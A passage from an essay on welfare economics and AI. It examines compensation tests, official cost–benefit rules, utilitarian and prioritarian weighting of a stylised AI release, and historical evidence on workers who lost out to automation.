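| Could these goods, shared out differently, make everyone better off than under… | Policy 1? | Policy 2? | Policy 3? |
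|---|---|---|---|
| Goods under policy 1 | – | Yes | No |
| Goods under policy 2 | No | – | Yes |
| Goods under policy 3 | Yes | No | – |

The goods available under policy 1 could be redistributed to make everyone better off than under policy 2, but not the reverse, so policy 1 passes the double test against policy 2. Policy 2 likewise passes against policy 3, and policy 3 passes against policy 1. A government could therefore make three switches that each pass the test and end up with the policy it started with.

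### When the sums come out positive anyway

In practice, economists usually add up everyone's compensating variations, counting losses as negative, and take a positive total to mean that the winners could pay the losers, without checking whether they could. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive even when full compensation is impossible.

In Boadway's example, as Feldman presents it, society moves from one efficient distribution of goods to another, while the total amount of every good stays the same. Because the original distribution was efficient, the winner can't fully compensate the loser and still gain. But the compensating variations add up to more than zero.

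The reason is that each of these sums takes the new prices as fixed. Suppose human services have become more expensive and AI services cheaper. Each person could then buy more AI services and fewer human ones, and regain their old level of well-being for less than their old purchases would now cost. The difference appears in the sums as money left over. But the total amount of AI services hasn't changed, so there wouldn't be enough if everyone tried to do this.

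Feldman lists several cases where adding up the sums is safe, including when there is only one good, as in the three-group example, and when relative prices stay the same. Constant relative prices are the usual assumption in official cost–benefit studies. That assumption is reasonable for a bridge but much less so for transformative AI, which could make anything AI does far cheaper relative to land, energy and the work that still needs a person.

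According to Ellerman (2023), which part of a change counts as a gain in efficiency and which as mere redistribution depends on the unit used to measure value. Suppose a worker who values an hour of free time at £5 sells it for £10 to an employer who values it at £15. Measured in pounds, the hour's work creates £10 of value, and the payment only redistributes money.

But we could also measure value in hours. The £10 is worth two hours to the worker and two thirds of an hour to the employer, so by this measure the payment creates the value and the work is only a transfer. This makes it harder to say, as Kaldor did, that economists can recommend a change on grounds of efficiency and leave compensation to politicians.

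### If nobody pays

Even if none of these problems arises and the release clearly passes, the test is biased towards people with money. Imagine an AI company has computing capacity for one more job, and could either plan an owner's holiday or check a replaced worker's medical scan. The owner would pay 3, but the worker, who has 30 to live on, can spare only 2. If the capacity goes to whoever would pay more, the company plans the holiday. The bias is worst in Hicks's version, because losers can't offer a bribe larger than everything they have, however much the change would hurt them.

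The British economist Ian Little made the best-known attack on the test in 1950. He considered a change that made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they "could (but would not) overcompensate the poor", as HET Website quotes him. He doubted that many people in England would see this as an increase in the community's wealth. Little thought a change should also have to lead to a satisfactory distribution of welfare. He was willing to judge distributions because, unlike Robbins, he regarded comparisons of people's satisfaction as ordinary judgements of fact. The release in the three-group example would probably fail his second condition, since the poorest group loses a quarter of its income while the richest gains 30%.

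Amartya Sen later put the problem as a dilemma. If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and we don't need the Kaldor–Hicks test to approve it. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have, since the owners' ability to compensate a replaced worker doesn't help her pay rent.

Defenders of the test can reply that it only shows what is possible. If a release passes, the government knows that the gains are large enough to compensate the losers, and can decide whether to do so. If it fails the test, no compensation scheme could make it good for everyone. This is a sensible use of the test, but it makes passing a reason to design compensation, not a reason to go ahead without it. Even then, the test may overstate the gains available for compensation, because real taxes and payments change how people behave, which uses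 up some of those gains.

Hicks was uneasy about leaving out compensation. He wrote that reforms had usually gone ahead without it, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers. But he did not think losers should always be compensated. In a footnote, he considered the "hard-boiled" view that people should have allowed for such risks, and thought it was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions.

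That may be fair to someone who invested in canals after the first railways opened, but it is less fair to a translator who chose the career at eighteen, long before anyone could have expected AI to do the work.

Some losses may also be impossible to repair with money. In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino objects that the usual theory assumes enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. If no sum would make up for what Rosa loses, the clinic's switch fails Kaldor's version however much the owner gains. But it can still pass Hicks's version, because Rosa can offer the owner only 30 to call it off.

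### Posner, Dworkin and the value of wealth

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made the test a general principle for law. He argued in the late 1970s that judges should aim to maximise society's wealth, by which he meant the money value of everything people have. He measured that value by what people would pay for a thing or, if they already owned it, what they would demand to give it up. Ellerman quotes a later passage in which Posner treats Kaldor–Hicks efficiency and wealth maximisation as the same idea.

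The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in the 1980 article "Is Wealth a Value?" with an example in which Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society's wealth rises by $1. In a second version, Derek is poor and ill, loves the book, and would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and might never read it. Society's wealth still rises by $1. Dworkin could not see how the extra dollar made society better in any way, even setting aside the unfairness of the theft.

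Posner's main answer was that people consent to such losses in advance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, and a person who expects to gain over a lifetime from rules that maximise wealth has in effect accepted the occasional loss. But Derek never agreed to take that risk, so Posner has to infer his consent from what would have been in his interest. That inference works only if Derek could have expected to gain. Someone who starts out poor might reasonably have expected to lose, because their preferences carry little weight when measured in money.

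### Does everyone come out ahead in the long run?

The best defence of the test rests on its effects across many policies. Hicks suggested in 1941 that people who lose from one change might still gain overall if society applied the test consistently, because they would benefit from other changes. DeMartino, who rejects the test, considers this the strongest case for it. Zerbe and Scott would drop hypothetical compensation as the basis for cost–benefit analysis and judge a whole portfolio of projects instead.

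Over many policies, gains can outweigh losses for almost everyone, even without compensation. Suppose a country adopts 100 policies, and each gives every person an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. On average, people will end up 100 ahead, and if the chances are independent, fewer than one person in ten million will end up behind. Nearly everyone would have reason to support the test beforehand, much as people might accept majority rule in Buchanan and Tullock's argument.

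This requires many policies, none large enough to outweigh the rest, and losses that fall on different people each time. Little objected that nothing guarantees the last condition. To see how much that condition matters in the three-group example, suppose three successive AI systems each bring one group 60, another 6 and a third −10.

| Group | Start | After three releases, if the groups take turns | After three releases, if the same group always loses |
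|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and AI engineers | 200 | 256 | 380 |
| Other workers | 60 | 116 | 78 |
| Workers the AI replaces | 40 | 96 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 468 | 468 |

Every release passes the test in both cases, and the totals are the same. But everyone gains 56 only if the groups take turns. Otherwise, the replaced workers lose three quarters of their income. A single release three times as large would cause the same loss at once.

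Transformative AI could resemble the last column. If each new system does more of the same kinds of work, a translator who retrains as a copy-editor may lose that job to the next system, while people who own shares in AI companies gain each time. The test could also make this pattern worse, because people who have lost income can offer less in the next decision, so their preferences count for less. And someone with an income of 10 may lose their home long before a policy helps them.

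Most people alive today are probably better off because of the machines that put hand weavers out of work, but that doesn't repay the weavers. The long-run defence depends on the losers themselves coming out ahead, so gains to their great-grandchildren don't support it.

DeMartino applies the objection to the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, which many leading economists supported although they expected some people to lose. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised Poland on its rapid move to a market economy, told legislators there in 1989, "The crisis will be over in six months". DeMartino assumes rather than demonstrates that the reforms did serious harm, so the example is not evidence that they were a mistake overall. But a country can change its economic system only once, so the people hurt by the change can't count on gains from a hundred similar reforms to offset their losses.

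*In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (Mukoyama, 2023) suggests that losers could also come out ahead by insuring themselves beforehand. In the model's numerical example, two kinds of people each have 5 units to consume. A possible policy would give the first kind 11 more and take 1 from the second, leaving them with 16 and 4. Before they know whether it will happen, the first kind can sell the second kind claims that pay out only if it does. If the policy is very unlikely, the claims cost almost nothing, and the second kind buy enough of them that everyone ends up with 10 if the policy happens.

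As the policy becomes more likely, the claims cost more. Mukoyama notes that the likely losers may then not gain, after counting what they paid, even if the policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. Everyone in the model also starts with the same amount. An office worker could try something similar by buying shares in AI companies, but this mostly helps people who have savings and bought early. Mukoyama accepts that unemployed workers probably couldn't insure themselves against a cut in their benefits, and low-paid workers whose jobs are at risk may not be in a much better position.

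### Official cost–benefit rules in 2026

Governments use a version of the test whenever they add up costs and benefits in money and ignore who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance, Circular A-4, in 2003 and revised it in November 2023.

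The revision of Circular A-4 allowed but did not require agencies to give each dollar of benefit or cost more weight when it affects a poorer person. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, calls this income weighting, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists it among the revision's new options. The revised guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but the Trump administration withdrew it in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but separately from the main calculation. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* for updating the circular again, with some caveats.

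Britain has moved the other way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow for significant public spending and for assessing regulations, says that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. It gives a formula for weighting each group's gains and losses:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

The incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. The Treasury also tells departments not to choose projects by benefit-cost ratio alone. A commentary in Civil Service World, *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, welcomed the new edition's stronger emphasis on who gains and who loses. But the guidance counts only effects on UK residents, so a British regulator using it to assess an AI system would not count the workers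 it replaced in other countries.

In the three-group example, the national median is 60, so the weights are about 0.21 for the owners, 1 for the other workers and 1.69 for the replaced workers. The release still passes, but only narrowly, with a score of 12.5 + 6 − 16.9, or about 1.6, compared with 56 without weights.

However, these weights use incomes from before the release. If the analyst uses incomes from after it, the median is 66, the owners' weight falls to about 0.17 and the replaced workers' weight rises to about 2.79. The score is then about −12, so the release fails. The choice would hardly matter for a new road, which barely changes anyone's income. For a change large enough to move whole groups up or down the income scale, an analyst would have to add up the effect of each successive pound gained or lost, which requires a theory of how much well-being each pound brings.

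## Adding up welfare, with or without extra weight for the worse off

To add up the effect of each successive dollar, we need a formula that converts income into well-being. A common choice is the natural logarithm, u = ln(income), which makes a given percentage rise in income worth the same to everyone. An increase from 40 to 44 then adds as much to a replaced worker's well-being as an increase from 200 to 220 adds to an owner's, although the owner gains five times as much money.

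The utilitarian test adds up everyone's well-being:

utilitarian total = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The prioritarian test puts each person's well-being through a further function, g, before adding:

prioritarian total = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g rises, so every gain counts, but it rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for less the better off its recipient already is. Utilitarianism is a single ranking of outcomes, while prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of g (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025). A convenient choice is g(u) = −exp(−u), which equals −1/income when u is ln(income). These scores are negative, but only changes in them matter.

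| Group | Income before and after | Change in ln(income) | Change in −1/income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and AI engineers | 200 → 260 | +0.2624 | +0.00115 |
| Other workers | 60 → 66 | +0.0953 | +0.00152 |
| Workers the AI replaces | 40 → 30 | −0.2877 | −0.00833 |
| Total | | +0.0700 | −0.00566 |

The release passes the utilitarian test. Total welfare rises by about 0.07, equal to one person's gain from a 7% pay rise. It fails the prioritarian test because, with extra weight for the worse off, the replaced workers' loss is about three times the other two groups' combined gains. The utilitarian result is fairly close, and would reverse if the replaced workers fell below 28 instead of to 30. Without any payment from the owners, the release would pass the prioritarian test only if it left the replaced workers with a little over 36.

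If each owner gave a replaced worker 10, the groups would end up at 250, 66 and 40. Nobody would be worse off than before the release, and the release would pass every test. The utilitarian total would rise by 0.32 and the prioritarian total by 0.0025. If the release only had to pass the prioritarian test, a payment of 6.3 would be enough, although the replaced workers would still be 3.7 short of their old income.

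### Diminishing returns and priority

An extra dollar for someone with an income of 40 adds five times as much to the utilitarian total as an extra dollar for someone with an income of 200, and 25 times as much to the prioritarian total. The factor of five rests on the claim that money does more for people who have less of it. The prioritarian figure includes a second factor of five, which rests on the moral claim that a given improvement in someone's life matters more if the life is going badly.

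The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a parallel between resources, which bring less well-being the more of them a person has, and well-being, which has less moral importance the more of it a person has. But the claim about resources is a generalisation that can fail. Suppose two people earn the same income, one of them is in constant pain, and a new AI service would help the healthy one slightly more. A utilitarian would give the service to the healthy person, while a prioritarian could give it to the one in pain. When the benefits are equal, as in an example by Adler and Norheim in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, a utilitarian is indifferent about who gets them, while a prioritarian favours the person who is worse off.

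The two claims are hard to tell apart in practice. A utilitarian who thinks that well-being is −1/income, because the value of an extra dollar falls faster with income than the logarithm implies, would reject the release by the same calculation as the prioritarian. So people can agree on how much weight to give a poor person's dollar but disagree about why.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill said little about why we should add up well-being rather than combine it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

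1. The moral ranking of prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) follows expected utility theory, so we can give each outcome a number and rank prospects by their average number, weighted by probability.
2. Each person's own ranking, of which prospects are better for that person, follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

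The theorem's conclusion is that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of people's expected utilities. None of the premises involves addition, so the theorem appeals to people who want to defend adding up welfare.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Its main step compares two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Lena and Omar both get a place on a training course or neither does. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets the only place. Each person has a half chance of a place in both gambles, so by the third premise the gambles are equally good.

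We can set the moral value of neither getting a place at zero. The first gamble is then worth half the value of both getting one. The second is worth half the value of Lena alone getting one plus half the value of Omar alone getting one. Since the gambles are equally good, the value of both getting a place must equal the sum of the values of each getting one alone. When only Lena's prospects vary, the moral ranking has to match her own ranking, so her part of the sum is her utility multiplied by some weight.

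Someone who cares about fairness might deny that the gambles are equally good, since only the first guarantees Lena and Omar the same outcome. That dispute matters most for risks that everyone shares, such as catastrophic ones. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if every premise is true.

The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles. If a strawberry is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the other two. Sen objected that this number need not measure how well the person's life is going. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. The equal outcome is therefore better according to the theorem, even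 though the two outcomes have the same total well-being.

A utilitarian therefore needs a further premise, Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge, this looks implausible at first, because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being as good as keeping what one has. Adler and Holtug (2025) explain in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* that the same kind of argument yields prioritarianism if we instead assume that people should be cautious about such gambles. Harsanyi's theorem can therefore support either verdict on the release, depending on how cautious people should be.

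Harsanyi thought that Sen was merely refusing to call utility by its name. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and we have to choose. Weymark (2005), in the later *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, credits two of Harsanyi's defenders with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked.

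Greaves may well be right about the word, but that would not settle what to do about the release. If we define well-being by the gambles that are good for people, we can no longer assume that it equals ln(income). We would have to find out how cautious people should be about their incomes, and if they should be cautious enough, the release would fail even the utilitarian test.

Greaves accepts another criticism, that the three premises don't rule out counting an owner's well-being ten times as much as a worker's. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as "weighted utilitarian" rules. Equal weights require a further principle of impartiality, such as that it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being. Most people would accept that principle, but it requires comparing different people's well-being, which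 Robbins said science could not do.

### Priority or equality

In a 1991 lecture, Parfit discussed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. Moving to the city would give the child with the condition better treatment, and moving to the suburbs would make the healthy child happier.

| | Healthy child | Ill child | Total |
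|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian family would choose the suburb. Nagel thought choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision. Parfit replied that the family could choose the city without caring about equality, simply because benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

Parfit separated these ideas because of what he called the levelling down objection. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must think that removing it is an improvement in at least one way, even if doing so makes the better off worse off and helps nobody. If a disaster after the release reduced every group's income to 30, inequality would vanish, but no replaced worker would gain. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see nothing good about the disaster.

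Parfit compared badly-off people to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a replaced worker's income of 30 concerns a prioritarian whether or not the owners have 260. Where the worker lives also makes no difference, so a prioritarian total would naturally include the foreign workers whom British guidance leaves out.

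In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) conceded that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive, since it is not absurd to see something good in equality even when everyone is badly off. The choice between the two views also matters less for ranking outcomes than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking is identical to one that subtracts some measure of inequality from total well-being. An egalitarian and a prioritarian on a licensing board could therefore use the same formula and both reject the release.

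### Putting the worst off first

Leximin goes further than the prioritarian test. It compares the worst-off people in two outcomes and picks the outcome where they are better off. If they are equally well off in both, it compares the second worst off, and so on. The release fails because the lowest income falls from 40 to 30, however much the owners gain. But leximin would approve a change that took the three groups from 200, 60 and 40 to 50, 42 and 41, even though the owners would lose three quarters of their income and the poorest group would gain only 1.

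A threshold rule restricts this absolute priority to people below a certain level. If the threshold is an income of 35, the release pushes the replaced workers below it, so the release fails however much anyone above the threshold gains. If the threshold is 25, nobody is below it before or after the release, so the result depends on how the rule treats people above it. One version, sufficientism, adds up their well-being as a utilitarian would, and the release passes. Another version also gives priority to the worse off above the threshold, and with g(u) = −exp(−u) the release fails.

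*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes something similar for an economy where AI can do most intellectual work. In this theory, gains elsewhere can't make up for losses below critical thresholds, though Ruan leaves the numbers to later work.

A welfare floor is simpler because it is a condition rather than a ranking. A regulator could use the utilitarian test but refuse any release that leaves a group below 35. The release would then pass if each owner paid a replaced worker 5. A floor is easy to explain, and its protection doesn't weaken as the number of winners grows, unlike the protection Fleurbaey and Zambrano found in ordinary sums. But if some people are already below the floor, the regulator also needs a rule for changes that help them without lifting them to it.

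Leximin and threshold rules share an awkward feature, which is that tiny differences can decide everything. With a threshold of 35, a change that took one person from 35 to 34.99 would fail even if it doubled the income of everyone else above the line. The prioritarian test avoids such jumps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also the only kind of rule based on well-being that meets all of these conditions, apart from basic ones such as impartiality:

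- Moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected, is an improvement.
- How well off unaffected people are makes no difference to the ranking.
- Very small changes in well-being can't overturn a clear preference.

Utilitarianism fails the first condition, since the transfer leaves the total the same. Leximin fails the third. A rule that multiplies the lowest well-being by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1 fails the second, because an unaffected person's place in the order can change how much everyone else counts.

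### Trade-offs within one life

People often accept a risk of a worse outcome for a chance of a much better one, and a parent may do so for a child. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that prioritarians can't explain why this differs from sacrificing one child for another. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, set out the argument with these levels of well-being:

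| | Disabled | Able-bodied |
|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 50 |
| Country | 20 | 90 |

In one version, the columns stand for two siblings who must live together. In the other, they stand for the two equally likely outcomes for one child, who will be either disabled or able-bodied. The country has the higher total in both versions. With g as the logarithm, a prioritarian chooses the city in both, for the same reason.

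But the cases seem different. If the single child moves to the country and turns out to be disabled, the person who chose can tell her that moving there offered her the best prospects. In the case with two siblings, the justification to the disabled child would be that the move benefited the other, who was already better off.

Agmon and Hitchens reply that prioritarians can also value autonomy. Choosing the country for the single child may respect what she would choose for herself, and that reason doesn't apply to the siblings. Otsuka and Voorhoeve had anticipated this reply by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that if we know nothing about what she values, we could assign numbers to her possible lives only by assuming that certain things are good for everyone, whatever they want. Many prioritarians reject that view of well-being.

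I doubt that this reply fully works, since a parent choosing for a baby still seems entitled to take some risks on its behalf. But the objection has little force against using priority to judge the release, because the gains and losses go to different people. It would matter more for an AI system that advises one patient about treatment. Many prioritarians apply g to a person's lifetime welfare, so a worker whose pay falls for two years and then rises for twenty might not count as a loser.

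### Many small gains and one large loss

Suppose an AI system saves each of its users $10 a year, every user has an income of $60,000, and one worker's income falls from $40,000 to $30,000. The savings of about 1,700 users outweigh the worker's loss in the utilitarian total, and those of about 3,000 users outweigh it in the prioritarian total. Even if the worker's income fell to $1,000, about 350,000 users would be enough to pass the prioritarian test, and a popular service could have many times that number. Many people find it hard to believe that saving a large number of people $10 a year each could justify nearly ruining someone.

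Leximin and threshold rules can avoid this conclusion, but only by letting one person's loss block benefits of any size. Another reply is that the users could easily compensate the worker. Together the 3,000 users save $30,000, three times what the worker loses, so a government that can collect a third of the savings for the worker doesn't have to choose between them. The objection still stands when the government can't collect that money.

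The legal scholar Matthew Adler, whose book is the fullest defence of prioritarianism as a guide to policy, could give a more general reply. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, summarises the book's main idea as using a prioritarian total to design large public policies. But the encyclopedia entry that Adler wrote with Nils Holtug treats prioritarianism as a view about which outcomes are better, which leaves room for other moral limits on what we may do. Someone could accept that the cheap service makes the world slightly better and still think it wrong to impose the loss. This reply is consistent, but it means that the prioritarian total alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a system.

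### Choosing the weights

Critics also complain that the choice of g is arbitrary. Parfit admitted that his view leaves open how much priority the worse off should get, and that we have to use our judgement. Adler's three conditions determine the general shape of the formula but not how sharply g bends.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a way to judge the fairness of automated decisions, adds a further condition: multiplying everyone's benefits by the same factor should never change which outcome is better. Applied to incomes, this condition leads to the formulas that Fleurbaey and Zambrano used, and leaves only one number to choose, the aversion to inequality, η. When η is 0, the formula adds up people's incomes. When it is 1, the formula adds up the logarithms of their incomes, and when it is 2, it adds up −1/income. As η rises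 without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

One way to see what η means is to ask what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution.

| η | Value of a dollar at 40 relative to one at 200 | Equally good equal income, before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 118.7 | Pass |
| 1 | 5 | 78.3 | 80.1 | Pass |
| 1.3 | 8.1 | 73.2 | 71.4 | Fail |
| 2 | 25 | 64.3 | 57.3 | Fail |
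| Leximin | No limit | 40 | 30 | Fail |

If we add up the effect of every dollar, instead of using one weight for each group's whole gain or loss, the release passes when η is below about 1.14 and fails when it is above. It therefore fails at the British Treasury's figure of 1.3. This method removes the conflict between weights based on incomes before the release and weights based on incomes after it, but the verdict still depends on η, a number that few voters have heard of.

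Researchers can use surveys to choose η, for example by asking how many owners would have to go from 200 to 260 to make up for one worker falling from 40 to 30. An answer of one or two is close to what the logarithm implies, and seven is close to what −1/income implies. Health economists ask similar questions about treatments, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the person trade-off method. They point out that the method assumes we should add up benefits across people, so it can't be evidence for doing so. People's answers may also depend on the wording, as they did when Freund and Özden asked about tariffs.

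A different method infers the weights from existing taxes. Suppose that giving poor workers one more dollar would cost rich people $1.50, because higher taxes lead them to earn less. If a government could do this but doesn't, it apparently values a dollar for a poor worker no more than $1.50 for a rich person. An economist can repeat the calculation for each income level, and an AI company could use the results in its own decisions. With a weight of 1.5 on the replaced workers and 1 on everyone else, the release scores 60 + 6 − 15 = 51 and passes.

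These weights have the advantage of being based on taxes set by elected governments. But taxes also reflect lobbying, habit and mistakes, and weights inferred from them can't show that a country should redistribute more, because the method assumes that its current level of redistribution is right. The weights also measure the value of one more dollar at today's incomes, so they are a poor guide to a change that takes away a quarter of someone's pay.

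Giving everyone the same weight is still a choice of weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes this point about developers who train a system to be accurate on average, which in effect treats a correct prediction as equally valuable for everyone. Similarly, a regulator who refuses to choose η and looks only at total income has set η to 0. It would be more honest to publish the verdict for a range of values. For the release, this would show that anyone who wants to approve it without compensation has to defend a value below 1.14.

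### Why these tests permit losers

All of these rules satisfy the Pareto principle. Both totals rise whenever everyone is better off, and leximin also ranks that outcome higher because the lowest level of well-being has risen. Parfit points out in the 2012 article that, when outcomes are certain, the priority view also favours any act that benefits some people and harms nobody.

But the principle doesn't limit the losses a rule can allow when some people gain and others lose. The utilitarian test allows the replaced workers to lose 10, the prioritarian test allows them to lose 3.7 if the owners pay them 6.3, and leximin allows the owners to lose 150 to help the poorest.

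Under these rules, it also doesn't matter who had what to begin with. If a change swapped the owners' and the replaced workers' incomes, each owner would lose 160 and every total would stay the same. The rules therefore avoid the Pareto test's problem of whether to measure a loss from today's position or from what people are entitled to, although a regulator still has to predict what would happen without the release. A worker who falls from 40 to 30 also counts the same as one who has always had 30. Anyone who thinks the first worker is worse off, perhaps because she can't keep up the rent on a home she chose when she earned more, has to include that in the worker's well-being before adding up the totals.

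## Who loses from automation: the evidence

A worker who falls from 40 to 30 has lost 10. Many studies of automation show only a gap between workers whose jobs machines can do and workers whose jobs they can't, which is weaker evidence of loss. In the three-group example, the owners gain 60 and the other workers gain 6, so a study comparing these groups would find a gap of 54 although neither lost anything. A study comparing the other workers with the replaced workers, who lose 10, would find a gap of 16.

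A new machine fails the Pareto test if it leaves anyone worse off than they would have been without it. The gap in outcomes between people exposed to the machine and a comparison group measures that loss correctly only if the machine didn't affect the comparison group. The gap overstates the loss if the machine made the comparison group better off, and understates it if the machine hurt that group too.

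### Weavers and wages in industrial Britain

British cotton handloom weavers are probably the best-known workers to have lost from automation. According to figures collected by the statistician George Henry Wood, a weaver's weekly wage fell from around 23 shillings in 1805 to around 6 in 1830. Prices fell by much less, so the weavers were worse off in absolute terms.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay the power loom caused. By 1820 their pay had already fallen to about 8 shillings, when Britain had only some 14,000 power looms and about 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers, including soldiers back from the Napoleonic Wars, had crowded into the trade. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered and why only about 10,000 handloom weavers were left by 1860.

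The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018) that weavers had gained from earlier automation. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers and raised their pay. Their high pay then made it profitable to develop a machine that could replace them.

Most workers did better than the weavers, but not by much. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, have estimated faster wage growth in the early decades.

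By Allen's figures, the average worker before 1840 fell behind the owners of capital but, unlike the weavers, did not lose in absolute terms. However, wages stagnated for sixty years, which is longer than most working lives, so few of the workers affected lived to share much of the later growth.

### Telephone operators and industrial robots

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that automated early with those that automated later, and used linked census records to follow individual operators.

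At least half of young women's telephone operator jobs disappeared soon after a city switched to automatic dialing. Women who reached working age afterwards were, on average, no less likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But the women who were already operators suffered absolute losses. Ten years later, they were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paying occupation or out of work.

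In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied how industrial robots, such as the welding arms in car plants, affected employment and wages in 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly European firms in those industries had adopted them, so that local American conditions wouldn't drive the results. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

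The comparison between areas gave effects nearly twice as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced them because areas without robots gain from cheaper goods made elsewhere, and they had to estimate that gain with a model. If their model is roughly right, workers lost in absolute terms. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found a different result in Germany. New service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, and existing workers mostly stayed with their employers in new tasks. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the adjustment.

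Acemoglu and Restrepo later studied wage inequality among 500 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure since 1980 to automation of the routine work that some groups specialised in. That result concerns relative wages, but they also found an absolute loss. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8%.

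### After a layoff

Group averages show little about the individuals who lose their jobs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan tracked Pennsylvania workers through the 1970s and 1980s, all of whom had spent at least six years with one employer. Several years after leaving in a mass layoff, workers still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise, judging by the pay of similar workers. The replaced workers in the three-group example lose the same share.

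Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that mass layoffs cost American men with established jobs the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades when national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years' earnings when it was above 8%. Sullivan and von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania also rose by 50% to 100% in the year after such a layoff.

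These are clear absolute losses, but most of the layoffs had causes other than automation. James Bessen and colleagues studied automation directly by following workers at Dutch firms that spent heavily on it. Over five years, the workers lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay on average, mainly through time without work. They lost much less than the Pennsylvania workers, partly because most people at an automating firm keep their jobs.

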